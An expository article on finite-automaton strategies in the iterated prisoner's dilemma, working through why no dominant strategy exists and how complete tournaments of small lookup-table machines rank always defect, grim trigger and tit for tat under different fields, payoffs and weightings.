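# Finite automata in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: how limits on memory change which strategies win

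## The repeated game, the machines that play it, and the meaning of "dominant"

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, a player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can base each choice on earlier rounds, so defecting now may reduce a player's later earnings. Economists, biologists and political scientists use the repeated game to model cooperation between parties with no authority above them, such as firms setting prices or states raising tariffs.

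A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of internal states that moves from one to another as inputs arrive. Any strategy for the repeated game that needs only a fixed amount of memory can be described as such a machine, and the number of states measures how much memory it needs. This lets us ask precisely which strategies do best when players have little memory, or when using more memory lowers their payoff. The best-known answer is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Whether tit for tat does best depends on which other strategies are competing, whether players make mistakes, and how much using memory lowers their payoff.

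### One round

One round of the game is the stage game. With the payoffs in Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), it looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates (C) | Other defects (D) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defection is strictly better in both cases, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. The definition also requires that R exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

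Repeating the game is not enough to make players cooperate. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect in it. Round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. This argument fails when no round is known to be the last. Theorists model that case either by giving each round slightly less weight than the one before or by letting the game run forever and taking the average payoff per round. The average is the natural measure for machines because a match between two deterministic finite automata eventually repeats a cycle of moves, and the average payoff over that cycle equals the average over the whole game.

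### The machines

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete plan that names a move for every possible past. Over T rounds a player may face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 different records of the opponent's earlier moves. A strategy picks C or D for each record, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) strategies. Three rounds allow 128 of them, and ten rounds allow a number with 308 digits. For a hundred rounds, Neyman observes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, writing the number down would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. Finite automata reduce this set to one that a person can list and compare.

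The type in general use is the Moore machine. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines it by four items:

- a finite set of states Q;
- a starting state q₁ in Q;
- an output function f, which attaches one move, C or D, to each state;
- a transition function g, which gives the next state for each pair of current state and opponent's move.

In round t the machine plays f(qₜ). If the opponent plays bₜ, the next state is qₜ₊₁ = g(qₜ, bₜ). The current state is the machine's only memory.

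Five strategies recur throughout the literature, and none needs more than two states. In the table below, a machine plays C in state c and D in state d. An entry such as "c / d" means that the machine goes to c if the opponent cooperated and to d if the opponent defected.

| Strategy | Starts in | Next state from c | Next state from d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | c | c / c | (no such state) |
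| Always defect | d | (no such state) | d / d |
| Tit for tat | c | c / d | c / d |
| Grim trigger | c | c / d | d / d |
| Win-stay lose-shift | c | c / d | d / c |

The three two-state machines start alike and leave c under the same condition, namely a defection by the opponent. They differ only in how they get out of d. Tit for tat returns to cooperation when the opponent cooperates. Grim trigger never returns. Win-stay lose-shift returns when the opponent *defects*, which looks perverse until one reads the rule in terms of payoffs: the machine repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. (One way of filling in the last column remains, c / c. That machine defects for exactly one round and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did.)

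Longer punishments require more states, because the machine has to count the rounds. Rubinstein's example, a machine that answers a defection with three rounds of defection and then goes back to cooperating, needs four states. No finite machine can play a strategy that cooperates as long as the opponent's defections do not outnumber its cooperations, since the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

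Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, show that the number of states in the smallest machine for a strategy equals the number of distinct strategies that it can turn into as the game goes on. Grim trigger, for example, needs two states, because after any history it continues as either grim trigger or always defect.

The number of states a strategy needs depends on the convention. According to its documentation page *Strategy Archetypes*, the Axelrod library, a Python package of prisoner's dilemma strategies, attaches moves to transitions rather than to states. One such transition is "if the opponent just defected, defect and go to state 2". Under this convention tit for tat needs only one state plus an opening move, whereas a Moore machine needs two states. Comparisons of "two-state strategies" across studies therefore depend on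 which kind of machine each study counted.

### One match, step by step

Suppose win-stay lose-shift plays a version of tit for tat that starts in d instead of c, and so opens with a defection.

| Round | States (win-stay, tit for tat) | Moves | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c, d | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | d, c | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | d, d | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | c, d | C, D | 0, 5 |

In round 1 win-stay lose-shift cooperates and its opponent defects, so win-stay lose-shift moves to d and the opponent moves to c. In round 2 win-stay lose-shift earns 5 and stays in d, while the opponent returns to d. Both defect in round 3, after which win-stay lose-shift shifts to c and its opponent stays in d. This is the same pair of states as in round 1. Since the pair of states determines both moves and both next states, the same three rounds repeat forever, and each player averages (0 + 5 + 1)/3 =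 2. The machines never reach (c, c), from which they would cooperate forever.

Two machines with m and n states have only m × n possible pairs of states, so some pair must occur twice within the first mn + 1 rounds. From that pair's first occurrence onward, play repeats in a cycle of at most mn rounds. Only finitely many rounds come before the cycle, so their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the match continues. The long-run average payoff therefore always exists and equals the average over one cycle.

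The long-run average ignores gains made in only a finite number of rounds. When always defect plays tit for tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so the long-run average is 1 for both players. In a match of 200 rounds, always defect averages 1.02 per round and tit for tat averages 0.995. This small difference is one reason why a theorem about infinite play and a finite tournament can rank close competitors differently.

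Cycles also show how severe a punishment is. Against always defect, win-stay lose-shift alternates between C and D, so the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Against Rubinstein's four-state machine, the defector averages only (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.

### Three things that "dominant" can mean

In the stage game, *dominant* describes a move, and defection is the dominant move.

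In the repeated game, "dominant" describes a whole strategy. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, give the usual definition: a strategy is optimal against a given opponent (a "best reply") if no other strategy earns more against that opponent, and dominant if it is optimal against every opponent the game allows. This is a very strong requirement. Defection is dominant in each round taken alone, but always defecting need not be dominant in the repeated game, because a move now can change the opponent's later moves.

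People also loosely call a strategy dominant when it wins a tournament. The winner has the highest average score against one particular field, a set of opponents with particular weights, so a different field may produce a different winner. If half the opponents always cooperate and half always defect, a strategy of always defecting averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and tit for tat averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If grim triggers replace the cooperators, always defecting averages 1, while tit for tat still averages 2.

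### Why the repeated game has no dominant strategy

If some strategy X were dominant, it would have to be a best reply to always cooperate. The highest possible average payoff against always cooperate is 5, and a player who never defects averages 3, so X would have to defect against it for the first time in some round t.

Now let X play grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects. Through round t − 1, grim trigger makes the same moves as always cooperate, so X faces the same history and must again defect in round t. Grim trigger then defects forever, and X can average at most 1. Tit for tat or always cooperate would have averaged 3. X is therefore not a best reply to grim trigger, and no dominant strategy exists.

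The two opponents require opposite treatment, and the only way to tell them apart is to make the move that ruins the match with one of them. A larger memory does not help, because the two matches have identical histories until round t.

Axelrod proves the same proposition with a different pair of opponents, always defect and grim trigger (which he describes as permanent retaliation). The best reply to always defect is to defect from the first round, and the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. His proof relies on the assumption that earlier rounds carry more weight. It would fail under the long-run average, where grim trigger is itself a best reply to both opponents, because it loses only one round to always defect and one round doesn't affect the average. The pair used above works under either measure. With Axelrod's weights, where each round is worth a fraction w of the one before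 it, defecting on grim trigger is a mistake whenever w is above one half. Even a two-round game has no dominant strategy. The best total against always cooperate is 10, from defecting twice, and the best against grim trigger is 8, from cooperating and then defecting, so the best plans differ in the first round.

Opponents like grim trigger, which Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful", are the only obstacle to a dominant strategy when the other side is a finite machine. Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, consider a player with unlimited memory who faces only connected automata, in which every state can be reached from every other. Of the five machines above, only grim trigger is not connected. Against connected automata, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy. It can experiment for as long as it likes and then settle into the best available cycle, because no experiment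 does lasting damage and the early losses don't affect the long-run average payoff. Gilboa and Samet add that the weaker player can sometimes use this to "blackmail" the stronger one, which does best by adapting to whatever machine it meets.

Learning by experiment how to make a machine cooperate can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang build a machine of n states that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has played a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, then begins to cooperate. For any strategy, some such lock stays closed for the first 2^(n−1) rounds. With 21 states, the strategy earns 1 or less per round for about a million rounds.

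### Equilibrium, and why it settles little

When no strategy is dominant, theorists usually turn to a weaker condition, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Two always-defect machines form a Nash equilibrium, and so do two tit-for-tat machines. A player who defects against tit for tat earns 5 in that round, but must then either accept 0 in a later round to restore cooperation, for an average of 2.5 over the two rounds, or keep defecting and earn 1 per round. Both earn less than continued cooperation in the long run.

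By the folk theorem, in the infinitely repeated game with average payoffs, any pair of averages that the players can produce by mixing the four outcomes can occur in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least 1. The players follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if one departs from it, the other defects forever.

This leaves a very wide range of outcomes. Both players may average 1, or both may average 3, or one may average 4 and the other 1.5 because the first defects every second round while the second always cooperates. Machines with three states each can enforce that last arrangement. Rubinstein points out that requiring players to use finite machines hardly narrows the range, since some finite machine can play any schedule that repeats after finitely many rounds. To make sharper predictions, a theory has to cap the number of states or reduce a player's payoff for each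 state used. Rubinstein proved that with even a vanishingly small reduction per state, constant mutual cooperation is no longer a solution.

### Why economists turned to automata

Herbert Simon had urged economists since the 1950s to study "bounded rationality", or how people with limited powers of calculation actually reach decisions. Rubinstein thought the idea had had little effect on economic theory because nobody had a natural formal model of such decision-making, and he preferred "somewhat artificial models" to waiting for one. Thomas Marschak and C. B. McGuire had already proposed using automata in economic models in unpublished lecture notes of 1971, and Aumann (1981), in *Survey of repeated games*, suggested using them for repeated games.

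Neyman gives a further motive. Theory predicts constant defection when the number of rounds is known, but people in experiments often cooperate. Even a very generous limit on the complexity of strategies can make cooperation an equilibrium of the finite game while both players still maximise their payoffs.

The number of states is a crude measure of complexity, and Rubinstein calls his own use of it naive. It ignores how complicated the transitions are and the work of finding a good machine, which may be far harder than running one. For example, a player who knows the sequence can open a 21-state combination lock in 20 moves, but finding the sequence may take far more.

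## A complete tournament of the simplest machines

A tournament organiser can avoid hand-picking the opponents by entering every strategy of a given size. Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1998), in *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, write a strategy as a string of moves and fill in the string in every possible way. They call the resulting set a complete class and have its members play one another. They consider the method objective because nobody chooses the entrants individually, but they warn that a strategy can do well in this environment and badly in a very different one.

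Benítez (2018), in *Autómatas jugando al Dilema del Prisionero iterado*, ran a complete tournament of strategies that remember only the previous round. Tit for tat came sixth in the tournament, which is small enough to check by hand.

### The sixteen tables

Each strategy is a table of four replies, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, where the first letter is the player's own move, and each reply is 1 for cooperate or 0 for defect. Tit for tat is 1010, because it cooperates after CC and DC, the two outcomes in which the opponent cooperated. Grim trigger is 1000, win-stay lose-shift is 1001 and always defect is 0000. Four entries with two options each give 16 tables. The machine's state is the player's own last move, so no strategy needs more than two states.

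Every table played two 200-round matches against each of the other fifteen and none against a copy of itself. Since nothing was random, the two matches were identical. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A table gives no opening move, because the first round has no previous round. Benítez dealt with this in two ways. Under option A, each player opens with the first entry in its table, as if both players had just cooperated. Under option B, each match consists of four series of 50 rounds, each starting as if a different one of the four possible outcomes had just occurred. That imaginary round doesn't count towards the score.

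The table gives the average payoff per round under both options. The descriptions apply to option A.

| Table | What it does under option A | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | always defects | 3.133 | 3.133 |
| 0100 | always defects | 3.133 | 2.683 |
| 1000 | grim trigger | 2.992 | 3.092 |
| 0001 | defects first, then cooperates only after mutual defection | 2.832 | 2.900 |
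| 1001 | win-stay lose-shift | 2.590 | 2.696 |
| 1010 | tit for tat | 2.504 | 2.179 |
| 0010 | defects first, then cooperates only after defecting on a cooperator | 2.502 | 2.330 |
| 0101 | defects first, then plays the opposite of the opponent's last move | 2.463 | 2.321 |
| 0011 | alternates D and C, whatever the opponent does | 2.367 | 2.250 |
| 1011 | cooperates, and answers a defection with one defection | 2.332 | 2.097 |
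| 0110 | defects first, then cooperates only if the last two moves differed | 2.177 | 1.837 |
| 0111 | defects first, then defects only after mutual cooperation | 2.003 | 1.707 |
| 1100 | always cooperates | 1.800 | 2.250 |
| 1101 | always cooperates | 1.800 | 1.882 |
| 1111 | always cooperates | 1.800 | 1.400 |
| 1110 | always cooperates | 1.800 | 1.376 |

Always defect comes first under both options, tied with 0100 under option A. Tit for tat is sixth under option A and tenth under option B. Benítez concludes from these results, and from tournaments of longer tables, that tit for tat is not the winning strategy.

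### Two of the scores by hand

Under option A, always defect earns the following from its fifteen opponents, in points per round:

- 5 from each of the four tables that always cooperate, or 20 in all;
- 4.98 from each of 0101 and 0111, which defect once and then cooperate for the remaining 199 rounds;
- 3 from each of 0001, 0011, 1001 and 1011, which alternate between cooperating and defecting;
- 1.02 from each of grim trigger and tit for tat, which cooperate once and then defect;
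- 1 from each of 0010, 0100 and 0110, which defect throughout.

The sum is 20 + 9.96 + 12 + 2.04 + 3 = 47, and 47/15 = 3.133. The four unconditional cooperators supply 20 of the 47 points.

Tit for tat settles into cooperation with seven opponents (grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, 1011 and the four unconditional cooperators) and averages 3 points a round against each. It averages 0.995 against each of the two constant defectors. Against 0010 and 0011 it alternates between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5. Against 0110 and 0111 its payoffs repeat the cycle 0, 5, 3, which gives 533 points in 200 rounds, an average of 2.665. Against 0101 the cycle is 0, 1, 5, 3, which averages 2.25. Against 0001 the cycle is 0, 1, 5, which averages 1.985 over 200 rounds. The averages against all 15 opponents sum to 37.555, so tit for tat's overall average is 2.504 points a round.

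### Why tit for tat never outscores an opponent

Under option A, tit for tat won none of its 30 matches. It drew 24 and lost 6, all to 0000, 0100 or 0001. If it opens by cooperating, tit for tat cannot win a match against any opponent.

The gap between the two players' scores changes only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects. When the opponent starts a run of defections, tit for tat is still cooperating, because the match has just begun or the opponent cooperated in the round before. The opponent therefore gains 5 points on it. Tit for tat then defects for the rest of the run and for one round after it, when the opponent cooperates and tit for tat gains the 5 points back. The opponent is therefore always either level or exactly 5 points ahead, and all six of tit for tat's losses are by 5 points.

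Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that in any symmetric game with two players and two moves, even an opponent who knows exactly how tit for tat works can never get ahead of it by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. In an infinitely long match, the two players therefore have the same average payoff. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) describes tit for tat as unbeatable but notes that it "can also never win".

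Duersch and colleagues prove that tit for tat can lose a match by at most one round's difference in points. Their proof also covers other rules, including always defect and grim trigger. All three are almost impossible to beat in a match, but their total scores are far apart. Tournaments of this kind rank players by points, so a draw at 600 points each helps a player more than a draw at 200 points each.

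Benítez also ranks the machines by match results, with two points for a win and one for a draw, as in a sports league. On that measure tit for tat falls to eleventh, and table 0010, seventh on payoffs, rises to third. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) counted match wins in Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit for tat, which had the highest payoff, came last with no wins.

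### What changes when matches start from every history

Under option B, tit for tat wins 8 of its 30 matches, against 1111, 1110, 1101 and 0111. In two of the four series, the opponent defects in the imaginary previous round, so tit for tat opens with a defection and can finish the series 5 points ahead. The proof above assumes a cooperative opening, so it does not apply here.

Its score falls from 2.504 to 2.179 despite the extra wins, because the imaginary rounds often keep two cooperative machines from ever settling into cooperation. Tit for tat and grim trigger earn 3 each per round under option A. Under option B, they cooperate only in the series that starts from CC. In the other three series, grim trigger defects in every round, and tit for tat averages 1.495 over the match. Against win-stay lose-shift, tit for tat's payoffs repeat the cycle 0, 1, 5 in three of the four series, and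 its average drops from 3 to 2.25.

Table 0100 falls from joint first under option A to fifth under option B because of its second entry, which makes it cooperate after it has cooperated and the opponent has defected. Under option A it never cooperates, so that entry is never used. In the option B series that starts from that outcome, it cooperates for all 50 rounds against a constant defector.

### Sixteen tables, twelve behaviours

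Table 0100 opens with a defection and always defects after its own defection. Its entries for CC and CD apply only after it has cooperated, which never happens, so it plays exactly like 0000.

The four tables that begin with 11 also duplicate one another. They open by cooperating, and they cooperate again whether the opponent cooperated or defected. Their last two entries apply only after they defect, which they never do, so 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111 all play always cooperate. The 16 tables therefore contain only 12 distinct behaviours, with always defect entered twice and always cooperate four times.

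This affects every average. Always defect earns 5 a round from always cooperate and collects that payoff four times. Replaying the matches under option A with each behaviour counted once changes the order. Benítez does not report these figures, but they follow from the tournament's rules.

The table lists the average payoff of the four best-known machines against each behaviour over 200 rounds.

| Opponent | Copies among the 16 | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit for tat |
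| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 2 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1.02 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1.02 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1011 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0001 | 1 | 3 | 2.975 | 1.325 | 1.985 |
| 0010 | 1 | 1 | 1.015 | 2.005 | 2.5 |
| 0011 | 1 | 3 | 2.995 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 0101 | 1 | 4.98 | 4.955 | 1.325 | 2.25 |
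| 0110 | 1 | 1 | 4.975 | 4.975 | 2.665 |
| 0111 | 1 | 4.98 | 4.975 | 4.975 | 2.665 |

Without its match against itself, each machine's score is the average of the other eleven entries in its column. Grim trigger then comes first with 34.885/11 = 3.17, followed by always defect with 31/11 = 2.82 and win-stay lose-shift with 29.355/11 = 2.67. Tit for tat moves up to fourth with 27.56/11 = 2.51.

Almost all of the change comes from the extra copies of always cooperate. If the tournament includes k copies of always cooperate and one of every other behaviour, always defect scores 26 + 5k and grim trigger scores 31.885 + 3k. Grim trigger therefore leads 37.885 to 36 with two copies, but always defect leads 41 to 40.885 with three. The second copy of always defect has little effect, since always defect scores 1 against it and grim trigger scores 0.995.

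### Which opponents can be exploited

Grim trigger's lead has a cause of its own. It beats tit for tat by 7.325 points in the column totals, and the whole of that margin comes from 0101, 0110 and 0111. (The differences against 0001, 0010 and 0011 cancel out exactly.)

Of these three tables, 0101 does the opposite of tit for tat at every step, 0110 the opposite of win-stay lose-shift, and 0111 the opposite of grim trigger. Each defects against grim trigger in the first round, so grim trigger defects forever after, while the other machine cooperates from the third round at the latest. Tit for tat returns to cooperation once these three do, so they exploit it. Probably nobody would submit such a strategy to a tournament, but a complete enumeration includes them.

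Here are the same four machines in four fields, with no self-matches.

| Field | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit for tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 tables (option A) | 3.133 | 2.992 | 2.590 | 2.504 |
| 12 behaviours, once each | 2.818 | 3.171 | 2.669 | 2.505 |
| The 12 without 0101, 0110 and 0111 | 2.505 | 2.498 | 2.260 | 2.498 |
| These four machines only | 1.680 | 2.332 | 2.167 | 2.332 |

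Without the three odd tables, the scores of always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat are within a hundredth of a point of one another. When only the four famous machines remain, grim trigger and tit for tat tie for first place at 2.33, win-stay lose-shift scores 2.17 and always defect comes last with 1.68. Always defect can then exploit only win-stay lose-shift, which returns to cooperation every second round.

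The payoffs in individual matches are the same in all four rows, and only the opponents' shares of the field change. Always defect does well when a large share of the field keeps cooperating with a defector. Grim trigger does well when some opponents defect early and then cooperate with a defector, and many others cooperate for good. Tit for tat exploits nobody over the long run, so it does well only when many opponents will settle into mutual cooperation and exploitation would gain little.

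### The payoffs sit on a boundary

Whether always defect or grim trigger does better in a complete class also depends on the payoffs, according to an exact rule.

Against a constant defector, a table's moves depend on its opening move, its reply after CD and its reply after DD. Every combination of these three has an opposite that makes the other move in every round. Grim trigger, for instance, cooperates once and then defects, while 0111 defects once and then cooperates. The 16 tables together therefore cooperate with always defect in exactly half of all rounds, so always defect averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round against them, including itself. Over 16 matches that adds up to 48, and leaving out the self-match, worth 1, gives the 47 found above.

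Grim trigger earns R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against eight of the 16 tables, which open by cooperating and continue as long as it does. The other eight defect at once, and grim trigger then defects forever. By the same pairing argument, these eight cooperate with it half of the time, so it earns (T + P)/2 against them on average in the long run. Always defect averages (T + P)/2 against the whole class, so grim trigger finishes ahead if R is larger than (T + P)/2 and behind if it is smaller. With the standard payoffs, both values are 3, so the two machines tie in the long run.

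With matches of 200 rounds, the opening rounds break the tie. If every machine also plays itself, always defect scores 3.000 and grim trigger scores 2.9925 under both option A and option B. Most of always defect's published lead therefore comes from the exclusion of self-matches, in which always defect would earn 1 a round and grim trigger would earn 3. Axelrod's tournaments did include a match between each entry and its copy.

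*A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2011) provides a check on the rule. Kretz gave each table a separate opening move, which makes 32 tables with a memory of one round, and ran the tournament with 17 different sets of payoffs. Grim trigger had the highest score with four of them, exactly the four in which R is larger than (T + P)/2. With the other thirteen, including T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, four tables that always defect tied for the top score. Kretz also looked at two other relations between the payoffs, T + S = P + R and 2R > T + S, but found no obvious pattern linking them to these first-place scores. The paper advises anyone who uses the game to model a real situation to check whether the conclusions hold when the payoffs change.

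### What happens when the weak entrants leave

After the first ranking, Kretz eliminated every table with a below-average score, added up the remaining tables' scores again without the games against eliminated opponents, and repeated this until all the survivors tied. With payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the survivors were grim trigger and tit for tat.

The same procedure can be carried out by hand on Benítez's 16 tables:

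1. The average score in the full field is 2.39. The four copies of always cooperate drop out, together with 0011, 0110, 0111 and 1011.
2. Among the remaining eight, grim trigger leads with 2.42. The two copies of always defect have 2.15 and tit for tat 2.10. The average is 1.88, and 0001, 0010, 0101 and win-stay lose-shift drop out.
3. Always defect now has only its own copy, grim trigger and tit for tat to play. It scores 1.01, while grim trigger and tit for tat score 1.66. Both copies of always defect drop out.
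4. Grim trigger and tit for tat remain and earn 3 a round from each other.

Always defect wins the first ranking by exploiting weak entrants, and the first cut removes most of them. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same pattern in the 32-table class, where always defect won the tournament but did not hold its place when each strategy's numbers grew or shrank with its score over many generations. They also explain that the strategies it exploits disappear first.

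### How to weight the opponents

Mathieu and Delahaye noticed that always defect appears four times among the 32 tables. They left the duplicates in because removing them "makes very small difference to the results". That is plausible for their evolutionary competitions, in which always defect fades anyway, but it isn't true of a single tournament. The 32 tables contain 26 distinct behaviours, since always defect and always cooperate each appear four times. With all 32 tables and self-matches included, always defect scores 3.00 and grim trigger 2.99. Counting each behaviour once raises grim trigger to 3.22 and leaves always defect at 3.00.

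People who rate computer programs and AI systems have run into the same problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) lists as a basic requirement that adding redundant copies of an agent or a task should not change a rating, and notes that plain averages fail this requirement. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call the property clone invariance. A copy of an existing strategy should receive the same rating as the original and leave all other ratings unchanged. They point out that repeated strategies distort the ratings of strategies that counter them, as the copies of always cooperate do for always defect. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a version of the problem in public rankings of language models, where users submit the test questions. If many questions test the same skill, developers can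 raise a model's rating by improving that skill at the expense of others.

The remedy in this literature is to weight opponents by their shares in an equilibrium of the game instead of equally, so that duplicates don't matter. When a game has many equilibria, somebody still has to choose one, and Marris and colleagues choose the one that players would lose the most by leaving. A different choice could give different ratings, so the weights still depend on a judgement about which equilibrium to use.

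Keeping the duplicates makes sense if strategies arise when someone fills in the four entries at random, or when random mutations change them. A quarter of all newcomers under option A will then be unconditional cooperators, so the weights of the 16-table tournament are right. Counting each behaviour once makes more sense if the aim is to test a strategy against the range of things an opponent could do. But that range still depends on a convention, since option A's opening rule leaves out 14 of the 26 behaviours in the 32-table class, including the version of tit for tat that opens with a defection.

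When the opponents are strategies that people designed, neither set of weights fits, and a few entrants can still decide the result. Rapoport and colleagues note that eight entries in Axelrod's first tournament were never the first to defect, and that two other entries, of the kind Axelrod had called "kingmakers", largely determined how those eight ranked. When Rapoport and colleagues let the eight play only one another, tit for tat tied for last place. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew the entrants for thousands of tournaments at random from 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament they ran.

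## Complete tournaments of larger machines

In the smallest complete tournaments, always defect and grim trigger finished ahead of tit for tat. A strategy that remembers only one round has few ways to tell its opponents apart, so tit for tat's low rank might occur only among very small machines. Larger complete tournaments can test this by using lookup tables with longer histories or machines with more states.

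### Tables that remember two rounds

Two rounds have 16 possible outcomes, so a table based on the last two rounds lists 16 replies, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 such tables. Benítez entered all of them in a tournament in which each played two 200-round matches against every other. Four tables tied for first place with an average score of 3.212. Tit for tat came 20,378th with 2.562, behind almost a third of the field.

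The four winning tables differ only in their replies to histories that never arise, so they are one strategy entered four times. It defects until both players have defected twice in a row. It then cooperates for one round, and for a second if the opponent defected again, then goes back to defecting. Sixteen tables that cooperate for only one round at this point tie for fifth place with 3.209.

Always defect averages 3 in this field, by the same pairing argument as for the 16 small tables. The winners gain their extra 0.212 by occasionally cooperating. Some tables defect until the opponent cooperates, then always cooperate. Always defect earns 1 a round from such a table, while the winners soon earn 5. Occasional cooperation loses points against always defect and grim trigger, where the winners average only 0.5. They also average only 2 against tit for tat, which would have cooperated throughout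 if they had.

More memory therefore produced a better exploiter. Tit for tat lost 65,536 of its 131,070 matches and drew the rest, because it finishes five points behind any opponent that defects on the final move, as half the tables in the class do.

### What happens after selection

A table that looks back three rounds has 64 replies. There are about 18 billion billion such tables, so Benítez searched them with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones. Each population had 40 tables. The algorithm made new tables by joining parts of the 20 best, with a one in a thousand chance of flipping each reply, and the new tables competed with the old for places in the population. After 200 runs, Benítez had 1,936 different tables, which then played a tournament along with tit for tat.

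Tit for tat came 565th of 1,937, but its score of 2.901 was only 0.065 below the winner's 2.967. In the complete 16-reply field the gap had been 0.651.

Draws explain most of the change. The winner drew 3,544 of its 3,872 matches, and tit for tat drew 3,632. Because their averages were so close to 3, nearly all of those draws must have been matches of steady cooperation. Only the few remaining matches could produce a difference in their scores. A table that others can exploit gives points to its rivals and tends to drop out of the population, so a long search leaves few tables to exploit.

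Benítez also bred tables against a fixed set of 40 strong opponents and updated that set twice. At one stage 271 strategies played one another, drew every match and finished with identical scores. When Benítez put the members of all three opponent sets into one tournament of 119, grim trigger came 26th and tit for tat 44th. The 16-reply tables took the last places, from 85th to 119th, although they had come from the 200 best in the complete field.

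Selection can also produce tables that are easy to exploit. In a final tournament of 1,687 bred tables plus tit for tat, the winner averaged 3.172 and tit for tat came 98th with 2.984. The top four won most of their matches, while the table in fifth place drew almost all of its own and averaged 2.995. Benítez had bred 1,252 of the entrants against opponents that all cooperated with one another. Breeding against such opponents probably does little to select for a good response to persistent defection, which would explain why the top four could exploit these tables.

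### Remembering one's own moves or the opponent's

Benítez's tables use the same number of past moves from each player. Kretz varied the two numbers separately, gave every strategy its own replies for the opening rounds, and ran each complete class with the 17 sets of payoffs used for the 32 one-round tables. The table below gives the highest-scoring strategy in each complete class for payoffs 5, 3 and 1, with self-matches included. The last two columns give the number of rounds a match needs before the results stop changing.

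| Own moves / opponent's moves remembered | Strategies | Highest score in the full field | Rounds needed (5, 3, 1) | Slowest of the 17 payoff sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 1 | 8 | always defect | 4 | 16 |
| 1 / 1 | 32 | always defect | 8 | 1,398 |
| 0 / 2 | 128 | after the opening, cooperates only if the opponent cooperated and then defected | 215 | 2,123 |
| 1 / 2 | 8,192 | defects, but offers one cooperation when it has just defected and the opponent has defected twice running | 2,188 | 2,188 |
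| 2 / 1 | 8,192 | cooperates at most twice, in rounds 2 and 3, then defects for good | 106 | 8,367 |
| 0 / 3 | 32,768 | after the opening, cooperates after three defections, or after one that follows two cooperations | 678 | one did not settle |

None of these leaders is a cooperative strategy in the ordinary sense. The one in the 2 / 1 class came first with all 17 sets of payoffs. It always defects after a short opening, which presumably moves some opponents into a state where they keep cooperating. Among strategies that remember three of the opponent's moves, Kretz found that most leaders cooperate only if the opponent cooperated three moves ago and then defected twice. The paper calls this strategy Mephisto, after the devil in Goethe's *Faust*, who is careful never to break with God completely.

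Tit for tat does better in Kretz's elimination procedure. With payoffs 5, 3 and 1, it survives in the 1 / 2 and 0 / 3 classes along with many others, 74 in all in the 0 / 3 class. In the 2 / 1 class, a variant that overlooks a defection in the first round survives. In the 0 / 2 class, tit for tat is eliminated, and the only survivor follows the same odd rule as the leader in the table, but with different opening moves.

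Changing the payoffs affects which machines survive the eliminations more than which machines lead. In the 1 / 2 class, the same offer-making defector comes first with 15 of the 17 payoff sets. Tit for tat survives with all eleven sets in which 2R is larger than T, but with none of the other six, which fail the usual condition that R exceed the average of T and S. With those six sets, every survivor opens with a defection.

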